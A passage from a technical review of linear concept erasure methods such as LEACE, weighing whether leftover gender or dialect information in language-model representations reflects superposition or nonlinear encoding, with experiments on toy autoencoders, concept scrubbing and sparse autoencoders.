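For each method, Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs, which makes every method look slightly better than it typically performs. The autoencoder's lead does not depend on one type of probe. A support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and another MLP predicted gender from its codes with 54.3 to 56.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 53.7. The autoencoder also trained 1.8 to 2.8 times faster than Obliviator without task labels.

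Some dependence still remains. For the tweets labelled by dialect, the researchers compared the HSIC between codes and labels with its value after shuffling the labels, in 20 separate samples. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected dependence. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 samples from one version of the dataset and 10 from another, when about one in 20 would be expected by chance. For unedited BERT vectors, it detected dependence in every sample, even with 1,000 tweets.

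### What the costs reveal about the encoding

The best erasers remove the concept in whatever form it takes, so evidence for either explanation has to come from what else they destroy. Both explanations predict such damage. Under superposition, erasing gender should also damage features whose directions overlap with the gender directions, while under a nonlinear code it should damage whatever shares the code's axis. The steep losses under LEOPARD would fit either explanation.

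Part of the accuracy loss comes from the correlation between gender and profession, regardless of how gender is encoded. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained an ordinary profession classifier on BERT vectors and compared how often it predicted each profession for women and for men. The absolute differences across the 28 professions summed to 0.57. After complete erasure, the predictions must have the same frequencies for both groups. To equalise them, predictions must change for some share of women and some share of men, and the two shares must add up to at least half of 0.57, or 0.285. Even if all the changes fell on the smaller group, 46.5 per cent of the data, at least 13 per cent of all biographies would receive a different predicted profession. (This calculation does not come from the paper.) Some of the original predictions were wrong anyway, so accuracy need not fall by the full 13 points.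 The correlation alone could explain the autoencoder's loss of about 8 points, but not KRaM's loss of almost 29 points or LEOPARD's loss at 50 dimensions.

Akbari and colleagues showed the effect of correlation by using the same DeepMoji network throughout and varying only which tweets they sampled. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated in the sample, erasing dialect until a classifier could predict it with only 55 per cent accuracy lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.4 to 74.5 per cent. When 80 per cent of the happy tweets and 20 per cent of the sad ones were in African-American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4 to 57.8 per cent. Because the encoding was the same in both cases, a steep trade-off curve is weak evidence for superposition unless the researchers have first balanced the data.

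Comparing models on the same biographies keeps the correlation between gender and profession fixed. Given profession labels, Obliviator erased gender from DeepSeek's vectors with only a mild loss of profession accuracy, but the loss was much larger for BERT's. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects the dependencies a model has learned, not necessarily a link in the world. The 13 per cent floor limits that conclusion, but the difference between models is real. Under superposition, it could mean that DeepSeek has more room to keep its features apart, with 4,096 dimensions to BERT's 768. It could equally mean that a more capable model gives gender a direction that varies less from one profession to another. Differences in size, training data and how the researchers averaged each text into one vector would also have to be ruled out.

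The comparison between LEOPARD and the autoencoder is more informative. When gender accuracy is reduced to about 56 per cent, profession accuracy is 65.5 per cent with LEOPARD and about 74 per cent with the autoencoder. So the dimensions that LEOPARD deleted held a good deal of information about profession that a nonlinear map could separate from gender. If the features are superposed, the map can read them one at a time and leave out those that reveal gender. If the concepts share an axis, it can keep the sign and discard the magnitude. The comparison does count against the remaining gender information being stored in a few dimensions of its own, because a projection could then have removed it with as little loss of profession accuracy as a network.

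## Networks with known features, and what would refute the superposition explanation

The superposition explanation fails for one small network whose features are known. LEACE completely removed a superposed feature from that network's output, along with another feature that shared its direction. In larger networks, nobody knows the full list of features, so a supporter of superposition can explain almost any information that survives erasure by proposing more features. The explanation becomes testable when researchers fix the list before they look at what survives.

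### Sixteen features in four dimensions

The autoencoders in *Hidden not Deleted*, described earlier, compress 16 independent feature values into four numbers. Each feature is zero on nine inputs in ten and otherwise takes a random value between 0.2 and 1. If $f$ is the list of feature values and $x$ the representation, the network computes

$$x = Df, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ux + b),$$

where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $U$ and $b$ make up the decoder. Because features A and B have opposite directions, the representation contains only the difference between their values. For each of 30 such networks, the researchers fitted LEACE to the presence of B on 16,384 separate inputs and passed the edited vectors to the unchanged decoder. The last row of the table shows a different approach, in which they left the representation alone and trained the decoder to keep B's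 output small.

| Edit | AUROC of B's output | Squared error on A | Average squared error on all features except B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Deleting B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| Training B's output to stay small | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

LEACE roughly doubled the error on A, which in this network amounts to losing A. A decoder that always predicted A to be absent would have an expected squared error of about 0.041, close to the 0.044 measured after LEACE. Any linear map that deletes B's direction also deletes the opposite direction.

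Training the decoder preserved A but left B in the representation. A linear probe still detected B with an AUROC of 0.867, and resetting one decoder constant to its old value brought the AUROC of B's output back to 0.820.

The paper also uses a nonlinear probe, an ensemble of decision trees, but never on vectors that LEACE had edited. The independence derivation implies that such a probe would fail there. However, LEACE estimates the direction from a sample, so it deletes a slightly wrong one and leaves a faint trace of B. All 15 other features are absent on $0.9^{15}$, or 21 per cent, of inputs. On those inputs, the edited vector has one fixed value if B is absent and differs slightly from that value if B is present, so a sensitive probe could beat chance. Researchers could avoid this by computing LEACE from the exact covariances, which follow from how the inputs are generated. The missing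 test would take little work, because the paper's supplement includes the trained networks.

### What it costs to spare an overlapping feature

As noted earlier, a linear edit that deletes one of two overlapping directions and keeps the other whole must stretch some vectors. *Hidden not Deleted* proves the bound in a few steps. Let $v$ be the unit direction to delete, $u$ the unit direction to keep, and $\rho$ their inner product. Write $s$ for the unit vector perpendicular to $v$ in the plane of the two, so that

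$$u = \rho\, v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; s .$$

The edit $P$ must satisfy $Pv = 0$ and $Pu = u$. Applying $P$ to both sides gives

$$Ps = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

so $P$ stretches $s$ by a factor of $(1-\rho^2)^{-1/2}$. This factor is 1.15 for $\rho = 0.5$ and 7.1 for $\rho = 0.99$. The stretching also creates false readings. With $\rho = 0.9$, anything that another feature contributes along $s$ comes out as a contribution to the spared feature, 2.3 times as large.

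An edit can avoid stretching by changing the spared feature instead. The paper's bound for approximate edits shows that an edit that deletes $v$ completely and never lengthens a vector must change the spared feature's contribution by at least $1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of its length. For $\rho = 0.9$, that is 56 per cent.

For one pair of random directions in BERT's 768 dimensions, the cost is negligible. Their typical overlap is about 0.036, which requires stretching by less than a tenth of a per cent. However, if the features to be spared span the whole space, a linear map that keeps them all unchanged is the identity and deletes nothing. With 10,000 features spread evenly over 768 dimensions, deleting one feature's direction by an orthogonal projection removes squared length equivalent to about 12 other features, or 0.12 per cent from each on average. (This calculation and the example of false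 readings are not in the paper.)

Opposite directions are the extreme case, and networks use them mainly for features that rarely occur together. The researchers trained another 1,200 autoencoders that learned their own directions, varying how rare the features were, the number of dimensions and how often A and B occurred together. When A and B were independent, 13 of 240 networks gave them nearly opposite directions (cosine below $-0.9$). We calculate that random directions would be this close to opposite in about 10 of 240 networks with the same mix of dimensions. When A and B never occurred together, the number rose to 116. Preventing them from occurring together also made each feature slightly rarer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of correlation.

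### A faint linear trace can look like a nonlinear encoding

Another experiment in the paper shows a linear feature that only a nonlinear probe can detect. After training B's output to stay small, the researchers also let the feature directions change and continued training on the other 15 outputs. In two control runs, they set B to zero in the inputs or trained only B's output. The table shows the AUROC of new probes for B. For the last column, they added random noise equal to 10 per cent of the representation's original root-mean-square size.

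| Training | Length of B's direction | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Other outputs, B present as usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other outputs, B set to zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

B's direction shrank because B disturbed the other outputs without helping to predict them. If $w_B$ is B's direction and $\sigma_B^2$ its variance, the paper shows that B adds

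$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\; w_B^{\mathsf T} H\, w_B$$

to the average error over the $n$ outputs, where $H$ describes how strongly the other outputs respond to movement in each direction. Gradient descent reduces this cost by shrinking $w_B$. The formula assumes a fixed decoder in which B does not switch any ReLU on or off, so it explains the tendency but doesn't predict the exact result.

Even after training, B adds its own small, fixed direction to the representation. Anyone who saw only the probe scores, 0.508 for the linear probe and 0.718 for the trees, might conclude that the network had changed to a nonlinear encoding. The 21 per cent of inputs with no other active feature offer a simpler explanation. A probe that detected B perfectly on those inputs, and guessed on all others, would have an AUROC of

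$$1 - \tfrac12\,(1 - 0.206)^2 = 0.685 ,$$

close to the measured 0.718. That the trees work this way is an inference, but the noise result supports it, since a little noise hides the difference between zero and almost zero.

This is unlikely to explain the large leftovers in BERT, because the other features are not all exactly zero when BERT processes a biography. Adding a little noise to the edited vectors would still be a useful control. If the noise sharply lowered a nonlinear probe's score on the edited vectors but hardly changed its score on unedited ones, the leftover would be faint, whatever its form.

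### Whether the network uses the leftover

Even if a probe can read a concept, the network may not use it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* separates claims about how a representation forms from claims about how later computation uses it, and only an intervention can test the latter. Conversely, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) points out that an image classifier may still use a cue that a linear probe can no longer find.

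The astronomy model described earlier shows that a property can be readable from part of a model that has little effect on its predictions. The model's attention heads move information between positions in the input. A galaxy's spatial extent could be read more accurately from one head's output than from any other's, with an $R^2$ of 0.767. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* reports that setting this head's output to zero changed the $R^2$ of the model's predictions of redshift, a measure of distance, by only 0.0005. The researchers also replaced the head's output with its output for another galaxy that had the same redshift but a very different extent. This moved the predictions by less than 1 per cent of the gap between the two galaxies' original predictions.

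As noted earlier, linear probes could read spatial extent again one attention step after LEACE had erased it. But the researchers had fitted LEACE to the average over all positions in the input, so its guarantee did not cover individual positions. If one position contains $+1$ and another $-1$, the average is zero, and attention that weights one more than the other restores the signal. The signal can return this way without superposition or a nonlinear encoding. The erasure also made redshift harder to read at the end of the network, where a linear probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.865, compared with 0.918 without erasure and 0.908 after an erasure fitted to shuffled labels.

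A model trained on edited vectors can learn to use what remains of the erased concept. *LEACE* measured the gap between genders in how often a profession classifier was right, as a root mean square over the professions. On the BERT biographies, this gap was 0.198 before erasure. It fell to 0.084 when the researchers applied LEACE and fitted a classifier to the edited vectors, then rose to 0.158 when they refitted a classifier to those vectors.

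The refitted classifier is linear and cannot predict gender better than a constant guess overall, but this guarantee does not cover differences between women and men within a profession.

Neural networks can also learn from statistics that linear erasure leaves in their inputs. Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers on pictures from which they had erased the class labels. Linear erasure made the labels harder to learn for every model they tried. An eraser that also equalized covariances slowed early learning even more. But after about 16 passes through the data, the loss of some networks dropped sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited pictures. The edit had apparently added higher-order information about the class. A network that keeps training with LEACE inside it can learn to get around the edit, much as networks trained against a linear adversary do. In *Shaping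 & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a nonlinear probe could still identify an image's background at the edited layer with an AUROC above 0.98, and linear probes could do so again within two layers.

### Concept scrubbing in language models

Concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE layer by layer, is a more direct test of whether a model uses a concept because it measures the model's own predictions. *LEACE* reports scrubbing parts of speech from seven language models, with about four million tokens used to fit the edits and another four million to test them. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text. The random edits delete a subspace of the same size. SAL is an older linear eraser that does not adjust for correlations between the vector's entries. The last column shows the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency.

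| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

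Whatever information survived scrubbing was not enough for these models to work as before. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, but the size of the increase in loss is hard to interpret. LEACE and SAL both remove all linear information about the concept, yet the loss in LLaMA 7B is 1.5 bits higher with SAL than with LEACE. Most of SAL's effect in that model must therefore be damage to something else. LEACE can cause such damage too. In three of the four Pythia models, scrubbing made predictions worse than ignoring the context.

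The random control does not show how much of the loss is side damage. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so 18 random directions contain only about 0.4 per cent of the variance on average. The directions that separate nouns from verbs probably contain much more, along with other information about the text. A stricter control would delete unrelated directions that contain the same amount of variance as those directions.

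Scrubbing also can't show whether the models use the part-of-speech information that remains in nonlinear form. After scrubbing, LLaMA 7B still predicts much better than it could from token frequencies alone, and this information may contribute to that. Researchers could test this by adding a nonlinear eraser at each layer and comparing its effect on the loss with that of equally large edits that leave part-of-speech information intact. If the eraser raised the loss more, the model was probably using the information.

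### When "it is superposition" is a testable claim

The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent some features as directions, and the strong form holds that they represent all features this way. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counterexamples cannot refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the feature was not one of the "some". The survey proposes that each claim should name the model, layer, feature and data, the measure of error, and how much error is acceptable. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that need to be stated separately.

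The superposition explanation of leftover information has the same weakness, since a defender can always propose more unlisted features. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* says that people commonly rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, and compares other repairs to adding epicycles, the extra circles that kept Earth-centred astronomy in line with observation.

But adding an assumption to save a theory is sometimes legitimate. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet and calculating its position. Observers found Neptune close to that position. Astronomers later tried to explain Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody found the planet they predicted. Both proposals were legitimate because observers could test them by looking for the planet. Assuming that there are unlisted gender features is likewise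 legitimate if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong.

One such prediction follows from the earlier comparison of crowded and uncrowded layouts. Suppose a fixed list of features $f$ accounts for all the gender information, each feature adds its own fixed direction to the vector, and everything else in the vector is independent of both the features and gender. Then the edited vector is the edited feature list multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus unrelated noise. No probe can therefore recover more from the edited vector than the best probe can recover from the edited list. This gives a ceiling that researchers can measure:

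1. Fix the list of features and record their values on each input.
2. Apply LEACE to these lists of values and train the strongest available probes on the result.
3. Apply LEACE to the network's own vectors and train the same kinds of probe.

If probes on the network's vectors clearly exceed the ceiling set by the listed features, those features cannot explain the information that survives erasure. The superposition explanation fails this test for "country" in BlueDot's network. The network has a fixed list of eight labels, and "country" showed no useful relation to the other seven, so the ceiling should be near chance once LEACE has removed the "country" entry. But LEACE would hardly change the network's own vectors, from which an MLP predicts "country" almost perfectly. For the ten hints of gender, the ceiling is 88.7 per cent accuracy, so probe accuracy up to that level after erasure would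 fit the explanation.

### Experiments that could go against superposition

In a large model, a sparse autoencoder could provide the list of features. Researchers would train it on unedited vectors and use part of the data to choose the dictionary entries whose average activity differs between women and men. Keeping that selection fixed, they would remove those entries' contributions from the vectors, fit LEACE again and train new nonlinear probes. As a control, they would repeat the procedure with an equal number of other entries of similar frequency and strength. If the superposition explanation is right, leakage should drop a lot when the chosen entries are removed and only a little in the control.

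Partial success would also be informative. In the ten-hint example, removing six hints lowers the best accuracy from 88.7 to 66.8 per cent, so removing a list that includes most of the hints should remove much of the leakage. If removing the entire list barely changed the score, the listed features would not carry the leaked information. Researchers should also probe the part of each vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If most of the leaked information is there, the test is inconclusive.

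Small networks with known features allow tests that vary one property at a time, such as width. The superposition explanation predicts that the information left after erasure in a narrower network is no more than the ceiling for its features, and often less, even though the features are more crowded. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives a quantitative prediction about width, but for reading features before erasure. For a linear decoder to read $m$ features, at most $k$ of them active at once, the necessary number of dimensions grows at least as fast as $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$, and a number proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough.

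Sparsity gives a sharper prediction, which is that as independent hints become rarer, they carry less information about gender in total, but nearly all of it survives erasure. In another calculation original to this report, each of the ten hints appears in 7 per cent of women's biographies and 3 per cent of men's, instead of 70 and 30 per cent. The best accuracy before erasure is only 62.7 per cent, because nearly half of the women's biographies contain no hint. LEACE still merges only biographies with no hints and biographies with all ten, and biographies with all ten now almost never occur. The best nonlinear accuracy after erasure therefore stays at 62.7 per cent.

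Correlation should have the opposite effect if the network gives correlated features similar directions, because LEACE then removes more of what they share. *Hidden not Deleted* varied all three properties across 1,200 autoencoders, but it studied which directions emerge and did not measure what survives LEACE across those settings.

Researchers could also compare the damage to other features with their measured overlap. LEACE changes the contribution of feature $j$ by

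$$-\,f_j\, \frac{v\cdot w_j}{v\cdot\sigma}\;\sigma ,$$

in the notation of the first section, apart from a constant. The change does not depend on whether the erased concept is present on the same input. The effective interference that Costa and Tolooshams define, which also depends on how often two features are active together and how strongly, is therefore the wrong measure for this test. In the 16-feature network, A and B are both present on only 1 per cent of inputs, but LEACE still destroyed A.

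If features overlap, features unrelated in meaning to gender should lose more when this fraction is larger. Deleting one direction causes only a tiny average loss, so researchers would have to pick out the features with the most overlap. A positive result would show that the network superposes its features, but not that those features carry the leftover gender information.

### Sparse autoencoders as judges

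A sparse autoencoder is biased toward the superposition explanation because it represents every vector as a sum of directions. In BlueDot's network, it could assign a separate dictionary entry to each of the four combinations of food and country. Removing the entries for "country" would then remove the information that survived linear erasure, which would seem to confirm superposition even though the code is nonlinear. Researchers therefore also have to check that each entry adds the same direction regardless of which others are active.

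Dictionary entries for real text often fail a related check. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the entries active on a noun with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives. If features add up, "yellow shovel" should keep the entries for "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". Wide autoencoders behaved this way on artificial data, but in language models some of the noun's entries switched off. The experiment cannot show whether the language model combines concepts in a more complicated way than addition or the autoencoder detects them poorly.

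When features are correlated, an autoencoder can learn the wrong dictionary if it is allowed too few active entries. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial vectors with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed 11 active entries, the autoencoder recovered the true features. When they allowed only five, it mixed correlated features together. Training favored the mixed dictionary because its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit.

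Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most autoencoders in common use allow too few active entries. In the gender test, an entry labelled "nurse" might then include part of the direction for "she". Removing that entry would lower gender leakage even if none of the leakage came from the profession. As a partial remedy, they suggest choosing the number of active entries that makes the dictionary's directions overlap least. In their artificial data this gave the true number, and in the language model Gemma-2-2b it matched the setting at which probes worked best. Even a well-tuned dictionary may contain entries that respond to several concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) finds considerable overlap of this kind and recommends weakening such entries selectively instead of switching them off.

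Nobody appears to have published the ablation test for linear erasure. The closest study, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), examines image generators whose developers erased concepts by other methods. It uses autoencoders trained on the original model, so the dictionary is fixed before the edit. The researchers compare which dictionary entries still respond to a concept after the edit, and test whether directions built from those entries can restore the concept. The same design would work for LEACE, with a nonlinear probe in place of image generation.

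A related test appears to contradict the linear hypothesis. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour, encodes a concept, decomposing it with a sparse autoencoder should reveal that concept's entry in the autoencoder's dictionary. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the right entry was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. The concepts may not be single directions, but the test could also fail if they are. Under the superposition explanation, a steering vector built from average differences would mix many correlated features, and the dictionary may have split or merged the concept. Running the same test on a network with known features would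 show how often it fails when the linear hypothesis is true.
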